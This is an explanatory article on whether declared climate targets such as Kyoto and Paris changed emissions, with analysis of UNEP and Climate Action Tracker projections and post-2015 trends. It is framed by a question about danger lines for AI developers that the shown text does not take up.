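# Have declared climate targets changed emissions, and would a declared danger line bind AI developers?

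## What a climate target is and what it would mean for one to work

A climate target is a declared limit on global warming or on the greenhouse gas emissions that cause it. A temperature goal, such as keeping the planet within 2°C of its pre-industrial level (in practice the average for 1850–1900), applies to all countries collectively and doesn't specify what each must do. An emissions target is a level or a cut that one country or company sets for itself by a date. Governments have declared both kinds since the 1990s, mostly through a series of UN agreements, and many companies have followed. Whether these declarations changed anyone's emissions is still disputed. Some people who worry that AI will erode human control over economies and governments want a similar danger line for that harm, a declared point beyond which it counts as unacceptable. Climate policy offers three decades of evidence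 on how such lines affect competing states and firms.

### Four agreements

The parent treaty, the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992), aims to stabilise greenhouse gases in the air at a level that prevents "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", early enough for ecosystems to adapt, food production to continue and economies to keep developing. It puts no number on "dangerous" and gives no country a fixed cap. In *The Kyoto Protocol*, the treaty's secretariat, UNFCCC, says the convention only asks industrialised countries to adopt policies and report on them.

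In December 1997 governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, which turned that request into binding emissions targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Union (EU). Together the targets amounted to an average cut of 5% below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no targets, on the principle that richer countries had caused most of the problem and should carry more of the burden. A country that found cuts expensive at home could buy emission permits from another or pay for cuts abroad. The secretariat kept a log of the trades, and the protocol also had a compliance system. The climate news site Carbon Brief, in *Two degrees* (2014), describes the protocol as hamstrung by the absence of the United States, the largest historical emitter, and ratification elsewhere dragged on until 2005. A second round of targets, for 2013 to 2020, fared worse and did not enter into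 force until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

Negotiators went to Copenhagen in December 2009 hoping for a successor to the Kyoto Protocol that would bind every major emitter, including China and the United States. They produced the *Copenhagen Accord* (2009), a few pages that endorsed keeping warming below 2°C and ended in two empty tables. By the end of January 2010, rich countries would fill one with an emissions target for 2020 and a base year, and developing countries would fill the other with whatever actions they planned. The conference did not adopt the text. Some developing countries objected to the closed process that had produced it, and according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009), the parties settled for a decision that "takes note" of it. The Paris Agreement nevertheless kept the accord's method of letting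 each government set its own target.

The *Paris Agreement* (2015) combined that method with a shared temperature goal. The parties aim to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. They also aim to balance emissions and removals in the second half of the century, the idea behind the net-zero targets that many countries and companies have since announced. Every five years, each party must submit a nationally determined contribution (NDC), a climate plan in which it sets its own emissions target, and each plan must go further than the last.

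Under Article 4 of the Paris Agreement, a party "shall" prepare and submit a plan that it "intends to achieve", and it "shall" pursue domestic measures with that aim. A government therefore breaks the treaty if it submits no plan, but not if it tries to carry out its plan and misses the target. Since 2023 the parties have also had to assess their collective progress every five years, in a global stocktake whose results should inform the next plans. A committee oversees compliance but cannot punish anyone, and C2ES, a US climate policy group, contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol's compliance system. A country may give notice that it is leaving once the agreement has been in force for it for three years, and its withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice. The agreement had 194 parties as of January 2026, according to UNFCCC's *The Paris Agreement*.

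The move to self-written targets widened coverage. The economists Tiloka de Silva and Silvana Tenreyro (2021), in *Climate-Change Pledges, Actions and Outcomes*, converted the pledges under the three later agreements into a common measure, the change they implied from emissions in a starting year close to when each agreement took effect. This was fiddly because the pledges took different forms. Canada had pledged a cut from its 2005 level, China a cut in emissions per unit of GDP, and Trinidad and Tobago a cut in transport emissions alone, measured against a business-as-usual projection. Many pledges measured against such projections leave room for emissions to rise.

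| Agreement | Target date | Share of world emissions under a quantifiable target | Change the targets implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | 2008–2012 | 23% | 7.2% rise from 2005 |
| Copenhagen | 2020 | 75% | 4.3% cut from 2010, or 10.2% with conditional pledges |
| Paris (first pledges) | 2030 | 83% | 7.2% cut from 2014, or 13.7% with conditional pledges |

Conditional pledges are cuts that a country offers only if others, generally richer ones, help or act too. The rise in the Kyoto row is correct and is due to Russia.

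### Where 2°C and 1.5°C came from

Neither number is a physical threshold that scientists discovered. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, suggested 2°C almost in passing in the 1970s. He reasoned, in a passage quoted by Carbon Brief, that distinct climatic regimes differ by only about 5°C, that the present climate is already at the warm end of that range, and that another 2 or 3°C would take it outside anything in the past several hundred thousand years. In 1990 a team at the Stockholm Environment Institute also proposed a 2°C limit, but warned that warming beyond 1°C might cause rapid and unpredictable damage to ecosystems. EU environment ministers endorsed 2°C in 1996. American diplomats reportedly removed it from a draft G8 summit text in 2008. The Copenhagen Accord included it in 2009, and governments wrote it into a formal UN agreement at Cancún in 2010.

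The *Copenhagen Accord* attributes the 2°C limit to "the scientific view", but Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues point out in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* that no scientific assessment ever recommended a particular limit. They describe 2°C as a political consensus on what policymakers thought achievable and tolerable. On their reading, most physical changes, aggregated over the globe, scale fairly smoothly with temperature up to about 4°C. Harm rises faster. For example, the number of very hot days increases about sixfold with 1°C of warming and more than twentyfold with 2°C. There may also be tipping points, but researchers understand the consequences of crossing one better than they know where it lies.

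*2°C* (Cointe, Ravon and Guérin, 2011) traced the figure through the negotiating texts and found no clear origin for it. According to the paper, the figure succeeded because it was the only one of a set of linked quantities debated before Copenhagen that the parties could agree on. It was the easiest to understand, but also the vaguest and the least directly binding.

The 1.5°C figure is more openly political. An alliance of 39 small island and coastal states, some of which stand to lose their territory to the sea, pressed for it at Copenhagen and got a promise that governments would consider it by 2015. In Paris it became the more ambitious half of the temperature goal. Much of the research came afterwards. The policy scholar Maria Ivanova recalls in MIT's *Why did the IPCC choose 2° C as the goal* that when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses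 climate science, decided to write a report on 1.5°C, there was no peer-reviewed literature on such a goal. Scientists hurried to produce some. *A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) also traces the figure to a political push inside the UN talks, before the IPCC took it up. The new studies showed that 2°C is considerably worse than 1.5°C, but they did not show a threshold at either temperature beyond which harm rises abruptly.

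### Compliance, effect and sufficiency

Asking whether a climate target worked can mean asking about compliance, effect or sufficiency. Compliance is whether actual emissions were at or below the target, whatever the reason. Effect is the difference between actual emissions and what they would have been without the target. Sufficiency is whether the targets together were enough to meet the temperature goal.

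Whether a country meets its target and whether the target changes its emissions are separate questions. Suppose a country promises a 30% cut and achieves 20%, but its emissions would have risen 5% without the promise. The target greatly reduced emissions even though the country missed it. Now suppose a neighbouring country, whose factories were closing anyway, promises a 10% cut and its emissions fall by 25%. It met its target, but the target may have had no effect.

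Checking compliance with a target is mostly accounting once governments have agreed on a baseline. Measuring the target's effect is much harder, because it requires estimating a counterfactual, what would have happened without the target, which nobody can observe. A simple method is to compare countries that took on targets with countries that did not. Between 2005 and 2012, according to de Silva and Tenreyro, emissions fell by about 8% on average among Kyoto's signatories and rose by about 18% among the rest, weighting countries by how much they emitted. This comparison is subject to selection, because countries that adopt targets may be those that would have cut emissions anyway. Kyoto also gave targets only to industrialised countries, so the comparison group includes many economies at an earlier and faster stage of growth. De Silva and Tenreyro therefore treat the raw gap as a crude indication.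 When they reweight the countries to make the two groups more alike, they still find an effect from Kyoto.

Another problem is leakage, which is when emissions move to places or firms without a target instead of disappearing. Under the UN agreements, countries count only what is emitted inside their own borders. If a steelworks closes in a country with a target and reopens in one without, the first country reports a cut even though global emissions haven't fallen.

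Even targets that have an effect and are met can be insufficient, if together they cut emissions by far too little. Kyoto's targets covered less than a quarter of world emissions, and emissions elsewhere were growing. The UNFCCC estimates that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires a 43% cut in global emissions by 2030. The first-round Paris pledges that de Silva and Tenreyro could quantify added up to a cut of about 7%, or 14% if every condition was met. These percentages use different baseline years, but the difference is too small to explain the gap.

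### How thirty countries met their Kyoto targets

Kyoto is the clearest example of how little compliance tells us about whether a target changed emissions. De Silva and Tenreyro could express the targets of thirty countries in tonnes. Together, those targets allowed about 10,057 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2012, measured as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The countries emitted 8,864 million tonnes, so as a group they complied with 12% to spare.

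This is less impressive given the countries' starting point. In 2005, the year the protocol took effect, they emitted about 9,443 million tonnes, so the targets permitted an increase. De Silva and Tenreyro put that increase at 7.2%. The two totals given here imply closer to 6.5%, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

Russia accounted for most of the slack in the Kyoto targets. Kyoto measured cuts from 1990, when Soviet heavy industry was still running, but much of that industry had collapsed by the time governments signed the protocol. The tonnages in the paper imply that Russia's target allowed it to emit about 1,080 million tonnes more than it did in 2005, or about 50% more. The other 29 countries together faced a real cut of 400 million tonnes, or 5.5%.

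The pattern is similar for individual countries. Every country whose target allowed it to emit more than in 2005 met that target, except Croatia, and Latvia and Ukraine beat theirs by a wide margin. Only a few countries accepted a target that required a cut from the 2005 level and then met it. The fifteen older members of the EU did so collectively, cutting emissions by 462 million tonnes when their targets required a cut of 258 million.

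Even that result only measures compliance. The EU's extra 204 million tonnes might have come from climate policy, the recession that began in 2008, or factories moving abroad, and the total for the thirty countries would be 8,864 in each case. A loose target also does not prove that Kyoto had no effect, because some of those governments may well have done more than they would have without it. The compliance figures cannot settle this because they include no estimate of what emissions would have been without Kyoto.

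### Three views of the record

People who accept all of these numbers still disagree about that missing estimate. Some, including Ivanova, think targets lowered the emissions path. She told MIT that she does not think so many countries and companies would have started climate plans without the Paris Agreement and its goals. Sceptics answer that targets followed trends already under way, such as cheaper clean energy or the decline of heavy industry, and that governments mostly promised what they expected to happen anyway. Others think a declared target does little unless national law and policy support it. On this view, the same promise can change emissions in a country with a carbon tax or a binding climate statute and have no effect in a country with neither.

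## Emissions and pledges since the targets were set

People on every side of this dispute use the same emissions figures, most of which come from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). UNEP publishes a yearly report on the emissions gap, which is the difference between the emissions that countries' pledges would produce in a given year and the level consistent with a temperature goal. The seventeenth edition, *Emissions Gap Report 2026: The point of return*, came out in October 2026.

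The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (GtCO2e) in 2025, about 0.1 GtCO2e less than in 2024. The estimate could be off by 5.5 GtCO2e either way, so UNEP won't say whether emissions fell. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels rose by between 0.4% and 1.1%, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). A drop of about 0.5 GtCO2e from land use offset the rise, partly because 2025 had fewer wildfires than the exceptional year before it. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London who worked on the report, warns against declaring victory because land-use emissions are highly uncertain and vary from year to year.

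Emissions grew by 1.7% a year on average between 1990 and 2015, and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, so growth halved at about the time of the Paris Agreement. Had emissions kept growing at the older rate, the 2025 total would have been roughly 5 GtCO2e higher. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 GtCO2e, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 GtCO2e. These figures are uncontroversial, but there is disagreement over whether the targets contributed to the slowdown.

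### How UNEP computes the gap

The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate what the world emits now, counting all the main greenhouse gases and including land use.
2. Convert each country's NDC into tonnes for a future year, such as 2035, and add the countries up. UNEP does this with and without conditional pledges, and makes a separate projection for a world in which governments carry on with current policies.
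3. Take a modelled scenario in which the world cuts emissions fast enough to meet a temperature goal with a stated probability, and read off its emissions for the same year.
4. Subtract the scenario's emissions from the pledged emissions.

If governments carried out their pledges in full, emissions in 2035 would be 11–15% below the 2025 level. UNEP's scenario for 1.5°C needs a 45% cut by then. A 15% cut would leave about 50 GtCO2e a year and a 45% cut about 32, which suggests a gap of 17 or 18. UNEP puts the gap at 16. The difference is unsurprising because the published percentages are rounded central values, and the models behind the 45% figure give cuts ranging from 30% to 60%. For 2°C, the required cut is 24% and the gap is 6 GtCO2e, so the pledges fall short of the easier goal too.

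UNEP also extends each emissions projection to the end of the century and estimates the resulting warming. This requires a further assumption about what governments will do after 2035, when most current plans end. For the pledges, UNEP assumes that governments continue efforts of a similar strength.

### A new yardstick in 2026

Until 2025, UNEP measured the 1.5°C gap against "no or limited overshoot" scenarios, in which warming would pass 1.5°C by less than 0.1°C before coming back down. Those scenarios assumed that the world would start cutting emissions in 2020. It did not, and UNEP now considers it too late to keep the overshoot that small.

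The replacement is a "lowest possible" overshoot scenario, in which strict cuts start from 2025. It gives a 66% chance of holding peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C, and about a 50% chance of getting back to 1.5°C or lower by 2100. The modellers restricted it to what they judged feasible. Rogelj explains that near-term growth in wind, solar, nuclear and hydropower has to reflect current trends and projects already planned, and there are limits on bioenergy use and underground carbon dioxide storage.

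Even in this scenario, emissions would have to fall by 5.7% a year between 2025 and 2035, faster than the 5.0% a year that the old benchmark required from 2019 to 2030. The world would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air over the century and store it permanently. The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026) equates that to around eight years of carbon dioxide emissions at the 2024 rate. UNEP is unsure that anyone can remove and store carbon dioxide at such a scale.

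Against the old benchmark, the gap for 2035 would have been about 25 GtCO2e. Switching to a weaker benchmark reduced the gap by 9 GtCO2e, equal to about 15% of world emissions, without cutting any emissions. Rogelj says bluntly that the smaller gap is not a sign of progress.

UNEP published both numbers and had good reason to make the change, since governments can no longer start cutting emissions in 2020. But the change turned 1.5°C, in practice, from a limit the world was supposed to stay under, give or take a tenth of a degree, into a level to return to after decades above it. UNEP still counts the new scenario as consistent with the Paris Agreement, whose goal is only "well below 2°C" with efforts towards 1.5°C. The new benchmark is also already becoming outdated, because its cuts begin from 2025 and emissions were flat that year. UNEP estimates that every five years at the current level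 add about 0.1°C to peak warming.

### Two estimates of where the pledges lead

Climate Action Tracker, a research project that rates governments' climate policies, makes its own projections. It published the latest in November 2026, in *Without rapid climate action, the world is heading to irrecoverable overshoot*.

| What governments do | UNEP, October 2026 | Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 |
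|---|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Also meet their targets for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Also meet all their net-zero targets | 2.1°C | 1.9°C |

The figures for warming this century look close but are defined slightly differently. UNEP's headline temperatures are levels that warming has a 66% chance of staying below, as Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming* explains. Climate Action Tracker gives a central estimate, with roughly even odds of more or less warming. UNEP's numbers would be lower at even odds, so its 2.8°C for current policies is not necessarily the more pessimistic estimate.

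The two groups also treat weak targets differently. If a country's target would allow more emissions than its existing policies are likely to produce, Climate Action Tracker ignores the target and uses the policy projection. They also revise their emissions data at different times. Climate Action Tracker's estimate for current policies has a range of 2.2–3.4°C, so a difference of a tenth of a degree is too small to matter.

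Both groups find little difference between the first two rows. Meeting every target for 2030 and 2035 would lower warming by only 0.1 or 0.2°C compared with carrying on as now. Most of the promised improvement comes from net-zero targets, which are typically due around mid-century, long after most of the leaders who announced them have left office.

Climate Action Tracker says progress has "essentially stalled for five consecutive years". Its estimate of warming under current policies was 2.7°C from 2021 to 2024, dipped to 2.6°C in 2025 and is now back at 2.7°C. It attributes the latest rise mostly to updated historical data and refined projections, not to major new policies.

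UNEP's estimates have varied more. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* lowered the projection of warming under current policies from 3.1°C to 2.8°C, and under pledges from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C. A change in method accounted for a third of the drop. In 2026 the estimate for pledges rose back to 2.6°C, which the Brussels Times attributes to the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to revised estimates of past emissions. With revisions of this size, an annual change of a tenth of a degree is very weak evidence of whether governments are doing more. The fall since 2015 is much larger (some projections before the Paris Agreement exceeded 4°C), although its causes are disputed.

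### Late, loose and conditional pledges

National plans with targets for 2035 were due in 2025. Only 60 parties, with 63% of world emissions, had submitted or announced one by the end of September that year, according to *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, quote UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, as saying that the new plans "barely move the needle" on expected warming. By 18 November 2026 the count had reached 167 of 194 parties, but the later plans made a negligible difference to UNEP's projections.

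Some of the targets require no additional effort. Rogelj observes that the countries on track to meet their pledges have typically set targets far above the emissions they would reach on current trends. Russia's Kyoto target had the same problem, except that countries now build the slack into their targets themselves.

Many other countries need stronger policies to meet their 2030 and 2035 targets. PBL reports that the G20, whose members produce about three quarters of world emissions, was collectively off track for 2030. The countries likely to meet their targets are often those that promised little, so the share of targets met is a poor measure of how well the system works.

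Many conditional pledges depend on money from richer countries, and if the money doesn't come, a government can also leave out the conditional cut without breaking its word. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft negotiating text from November 2026, puts the costed needs in developing countries' plans at $455–584 billion a year. UNEP's gap of 16 GtCO2e for 2035 counts the conditional pledges as fully delivered, so the gap would be larger if they were not.

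Some countries set targets against a projection of their own future emissions, as Trinidad and Tobago did for transport. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes today, forecasts 180 million for 2035 and promises to come in 30% below the forecast. Its target is 126 million tonnes, a 26% increase on today. If a more realistic forecast had been 140 million, the promised 30% cut would be a 10% cut, and if it had been 120 million, there would be no cut at all. The government that makes the promise also makes the forecast, and a higher forecast makes the same target sound more ambitious. Outsiders can dispute the forecast, but they can't really test it even when the target year arrives, because policies will have changed emissions by then.

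### China's target for 2035

China emits about 30% of the world's greenhouse gases, or roughly 17.5 GtCO2e a year. It has pledged to cut emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035. According to Dawn's *World will overshoot 1.5°C climate goal, UN says* (2025), China tends to set modest targets.

The emissions this target allows depend on the height of the peak, which China did not specify. If emissions have already peaked at around the current level, which Tandon and Keating mention as a possibility, the target allows 15.8 to 16.3 GtCO2e in 2035, a cut of 1.2 to 1.8 GtCO2e. If emissions first rise another 5%, the same percentage cuts allow 16.6 to 17.1 GtCO2e, only about 2–5% below today. A higher peak makes the target easier to reach, so the wording gives China no reason to peak early or low.

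China's target looks small next to UNEP's benchmark. If China cut its emissions by the 45% that the world needs, it would emit under 10 GtCO2e in 2035, at least 6 GtCO2e less than it has promised. That difference is well over a third of the global gap. But countries have not agreed that each should cut by the same percentage. China can argue that richer countries, which have been emitting for longer, should cut faster, and the Paris Agreement does not settle the question.

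China may well beat its 7–10% target, given how quickly it is installing renewable energy. The target would not necessarily be the cause, because China may have chosen that range because it expected to do better.

### The US withdrawal

The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. UNEP's 2025 report estimated that the withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of the improvement in its projections. Climate Action Tracker puts the effect at 0.06–0.07°C by the end of the century, calculated by removing the US targets for the coming decade and for net zero from its scenario. The two estimates don't independently confirm each other, since UNEP's 2026 report draws on Climate Action Tracker's data.

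The estimate of a tenth of a degree is the difference in warming between a scenario in which the United States keeps its pledges and one in which it has none. It does not measure the effect of leaving the treaty on emissions, because much of the same warming would have followed if the country had stayed in and missed its targets. The estimate also leaves out any effect on other governments, which might feel less bound by their own pledges once the second-largest emitter has left.

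Changes in US domestic policy probably matter more than the country's formal exit from the Paris Agreement. Rogelj attributes the worse outlook in 2026 mainly to the rollback of US climate policies. The United States had the largest increase in emissions of any country in 2025, largely because it burned more coal, according to The Irish Times' *‘Sobering’: Carbon emissions from oil, gas and coal continue to rise* (2026). It was still a party to the agreement throughout that year because its withdrawal had not yet taken effect.

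### COP31 and the pledges

Governments had a chance to respond to these figures at COP31, the annual UN climate summit, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. The draft of its main political statement, the "Antalya pact", expressed "deep concern" that warming would exceed 1.5°C. It urged the countries that had not yet submitted a new plan to do so as soon as possible, and all governments to try to "overachieve" their existing targets, with rich countries taking the lead.

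Even that pact failed when the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that they did so after a text emerged without clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Accounts differ on who was to blame. In *‘Antalya pact’ at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of the EU, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for insisting on language about a transition away from fossil fuels that many developing countries opposed. They add that many of those countries were willing to accept the pact despite its weaknesses on finance.

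About 80 countries signed up, outside the formal negotiations, to a global target of getting 35% of final energy use from electricity by 2035. This is another collective goal, and it does not change any country's emissions target.

Governments' failure to agree on guidance for the features of NDCs was less conspicuous but may matter more for the quality of future pledges. The guidance could have included tighter rules on matters such as baselines and conditions. Chatterjee and Kung report that governments also reached no consensus on the work programme meant to speed up emissions cuts this decade. Under the UN's draft rules of procedure, both items automatically go onto the agenda of the next summit.

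## The case that targets lowered the emissions path

People who credit the targets accept that current pledges fall far short of limiting warming to 1.5°C, but argue that the world would be heading for a much hotter century without the Paris Agreement. UN Climate Change (2025), the treaty's secretariat, says warming would have reached up to 5°C, and that cooperation and national plans have roughly halved that. In Climate Action Tracker's *Projected warming from Paris pledges drops to 2.4 degrees after US Summit*, Bill Hare, head of the research institute Climate Analytics, said the agreement was clearly "driving change, spurring governments into adopting stronger targets". UNEP also credits the accord with a key role in lowering temperature projections and spurring renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025).

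The argument has three premises:

1. Projected warming has fallen since 2015.
2. It fell because of climate policy and cheap clean technology.
3. Targets caused part of both.

Defenders of targets usually cite Climate Action Tracker for the falling projections. Just before the Paris summit, it estimated that current policies would lead to 3.6°C of warming by 2100. Its estimate was 2.7°C by 2021 and is the same today, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Historical Progress*. Niklas Höhne of NewClimate Institute, which runs the tracker with Climate Analytics, cites these estimates in Climate Action Tracker's *little change in warming outlook now for four years* as evidence that "the Paris Agreement works".

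There is also good evidence that policy and technology contributed. *联合国环境署：全球减排有成效但力度仍不足* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua on UNEP's latest findings, says that between 2013 and 2025 the world added three times as much renewable power capacity, and seven times as much solar capacity, as forecasters had expected in 2015. UNEP estimates that solar and wind avoided 4.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. That is not far below the roughly 5 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent by which emissions have undershot their pre-2015 trend, although some of the avoided emissions came from panels and turbines that were already running in 2015.

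UNEP also counted 69 large drops in emissions, in whole countries or single sectors, between 2000 and 2020. In 63 cases, a government had introduced or strengthened a climate policy within two years of the drop. This fits the premise that policy matters, but it isn't decisive. Many governments adopt some climate policy every year or two, so plenty of drops would follow one by chance, and the count omits policies that no drop followed. It is harder to tell whether the targets led to the policies.

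### How a target could change emissions

Defenders describe three ways in which a declared target might lower emissions even though nobody can enforce it.

One way targets could lower emissions is by giving governments a common reference. Under the Paris Agreement, governments write their own targets toward the same temperature goal, and each plan is expected to reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". A minister who wants a stronger target can point to the goal and to what other countries have offered. Governments did strengthen their targets when they updated them around 2021. Climate Action Tracker attributed the latest fall in its most optimistic projection more to the new 2030 targets than to additional net-zero announcements. But Hare warned at the time that most governments did not yet have policies to meet their pledges.

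Targets might also send firms a signal about future markets. Power stations and car factories can run for decades, so companies that build them have to guess what governments will allow in 2040. If nearly every government has promised to eliminate net emissions, coal looks like a riskier investment and batteries a safer one. Climate Analytics' *The Paris Agreement is working* (2025) says that fossil fuels attracted more investment than renewables around the time of the summit. By 2023, clean energy got about $1.70 for every dollar invested in fossil fuels, and it now gets over $2 trillion a year, around twice as much as fossil fuels. Climate Analytics calls this "Paris in action". But the same shift would have happened if investors had ignored Paris and responded only to the falling price of solar power, so the investment totals can't show how much the signal contributed.

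Finally, a shared goal gives reviewers a standard for judging pledges. Without one, UNEP could still add up the pledges, but governments could dispute any standard it chose. Investors can judge firms against the same goal. Nearly 25,000 firms, which make up about two thirds of the world's stock market value, report climate data through the disclosure organisation CDP. Reporting makes it easier to criticise firms that fall behind, but doesn't force them to cut emissions.

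The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked policymakers and other climate experts what would have happened without the Paris Agreement. Between 76% and 79% agreed that national emissions targets were stronger than they would otherwise have been, and 68–76% agreed that emissions were lower. The respondents also expected technology without supporting policy to deliver 11–12% of the progress needed to limit warming to 1.5°C, compared with 61–67% from regulation, market-based measures and support for green innovation.

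The survey shows that informed people believe in the effect, but it does not measure it. None of the respondents could observe what would have happened without Paris, and many of them work on the policies they were judging. About 70% of government respondents called their country's climate policies stringent, compared with 52% of the other experts, so some government respondents may be overrating their own policies.

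### What changed after 2015

Adrian Raftery, a statistician at the University of Washington, and two former graduate students there, Jitong Jiang and Skylar Shi, looked for a change in the emissions data themselves. Their 2025 paper in *Communications Earth and Environment* splits each country's carbon dioxide emissions into three factors:

emissions = population × economic output per person × emission intensity

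A country's carbon dioxide emissions equal, by definition, its population times its economic output per person times its emission intensity, which is the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of output. Separating these factors helps distinguish a country that pollutes less because it has become cleaner from one that pollutes less because it has become poorer. Raftery regards intensity as the only one of the three that policy can realistically control, since few voters want lower incomes and population changes slowly.

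The Royal Statistical Society's *Did the Paris Climate Agreement work?* explains the method. The researchers modelled each factor separately for every country, but linked the models so that estimates for countries with poor data could draw on patterns in other countries. They fitted the models to data from 1960 to 2015, projected a range of outcomes if the old patterns had continued, and compared that range with what countries actually did up to 2024. To convert emissions into temperatures, they used the IPCC's finding that warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide emitted so far.

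Emission intensity fell by 3.1% a year after 2015, compared with 1.1% a year before, according to the University of Washington. The pledges implied a fall of about 4% a year, so countries came much closer to the promised rate than they would have on the old trend. Total emissions still rose by almost 1% a year. In *Did the Paris Climate Agreement Work?*, his account of the study, Raftery attributes this to faster economic growth. He writes that output per person grew by 4% a year from 2015 to 2024, up from 2% a year between 1960 and 2015. China is the clearest example. It cut its emission intensity by 36% by 2024, but its emissions rose because its economy grew so much.

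The 4% growth figure fits the other numbers better if it refers to total output rather than output per person. World population grew by about 1% a year over this period, so 4% growth in output per person and a 3% fall in intensity should have raised emissions by about 2% a year, twice what the researchers report. Even for total output, 4% looks high next to figures from the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British think tank. Smeeton's *Paris Agreement at ten* reports that the world economy grew by just under 28% in the decade after Paris, or about 2.5% a year. Some measures of world output give more weight to fast-growing poorer countries, which probably explains part of the difference.

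Emission intensity is emissions divided by output, so overstating economic growth also overstates the fall in intensity. Smeeton estimates that greenhouse gas emissions rose by a little over 3% over the same decade. Together, his figures imply that emissions per unit of output fell by about a fifth, or just over 2% a year. That is still about twice the old rate for carbon dioxide, so the main finding holds in a weaker form. The claim that economic growth sped up after 2015 is much less certain. Growth could have offset most of the fall in intensity without speeding up.

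### Why the projection fell by only 0.2°C

The researchers also projected warming to 2100 on several assumptions.

| Assumption | Median warming by 2100 | Chance of staying below 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Trends up to 2015 continue (estimate from 2021) | 2.8°C | 5% |
| Trends up to 2024 continue | 2.4°C | 17% |
| All countries meet their pledges and keep improving at the same rate | 2.1°C | 34% |
| The same, but the United States follows its current trend | 2.2°C | 27% |

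Raftery says projected warming has fallen from 2.8°C to 2.4°C since Paris. The Royal Statistical Society starts from 2.6°C, which makes the fall only 0.2°C. The 2.8°C figure comes from Raftery's 2021 paper with Peiran Liu, and he says the new study updated both the methods and the data. The 2.6°C figure is probably what the revised method gives for the pre-2015 trend. If so, the smaller fall is the fairer comparison, and the change of method also explains some of the rise from 5% to 17% in the chance of staying below 2°C.

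Warming depends on the total emitted, so the fall of 0.2°C is smaller than the change in projected annual emissions might suggest. On the old trend, annual emissions stayed roughly flat until 2100, while on the new one they decline by 64%. But a slow decline still adds to the total every year. If emissions fell in a straight line to 36% of today's level by 2100, the total emitted between now and then would be only about a third lower than if they had stayed flat, and the reduction would be smaller if most of the decline came late in the century. Both projections also include the same warming that has already happened.

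The 2.1°C projection is optimistic. Most pledges end in 2030, but the researchers assume that every country meets its pledge and then keeps improving at the same pace for another seventy years. Raftery considers the projection without the United States optimistic too, because it assumes that the country carries on as before even though its president wants it to burn more fossil fuel.

The researchers found a change in trend, but their method only compares the years before and after 2015, so it can't separate the effect of the Paris Agreement from that of anything else that changed in those years. The 1.1% baseline is also an average over 55 years, which is a poor guide to how fast intensity was already falling by 2014. Raftery told his university's press office that efforts made in response to the agreement "did change the course of things". His data support only the more cautious statement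 in his own account, where he writes that the team can't be sure Paris caused the improvement but that the data are consistent with it.

### Were the early projections too high?

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the starting point, and defenders of Paris disagree about it. UN Climate Change starts from as much as 5°C of warming. Climate Central's *Ten years of the Paris Agreement* puts warming under pre-2015 policies at 4°C, and Climate Action Tracker uses 3.6°C. UNEP's figure, as PBL summarises it, is 3–3.5°C, while the revised calculation by Jiang, Shi and Raftery seems to start from 2.6°C. Estimates of where current policies or trends now lead are much closer together, at 2.4–2.8°C. The claimed benefit therefore ranges from 0.2°C to about 2.5°C, mostly because people disagree about how much the world would otherwise have warmed, though differing definitions account for some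 of the spread.

Climate Action Tracker builds its projections from governments' policies, which requires assuming how quickly clean technology will spread. Forecasters in 2015 expected about a seventh of the solar capacity that the world has since added. To the extent that the 3.6°C estimate relied on similar expectations, it was too high, and part of the later fall corrected that error. Jiang, Shi and Raftery, who extrapolate from past data without forecasting solar power separately, find the smallest fall. This suggests that assumptions about technology account for some of the larger falls.

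Defenders can reply that the forecasts failed because governments acted on their promises. A forecast of what will happen without action isn't mistaken just because someone then acts. This reply is fair if climate targets made solar power cheap.

### Who made solar power cheap

The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth each time the total number ever made has doubled, so people who buy panels while they are expensive lower the price for later buyers. Subsidies can pay for those early purchases.

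Germany's climate and renewable energy goals helped make solar panels much cheaper. A 2000 law guaranteed owners of solar panels an above-market price for their electricity for twenty years, and it listed protecting the climate and meeting German and EU renewable energy goals among its purposes. German demand, and later demand from Spain and Italy, gave Chinese manufacturers a reason to build very large factories. China introduced a national subsidy for solar electricity in 2011, which gave those factories customers at home. By the 2015 Paris climate conference, panels cost a small fraction of what they had in 2000.

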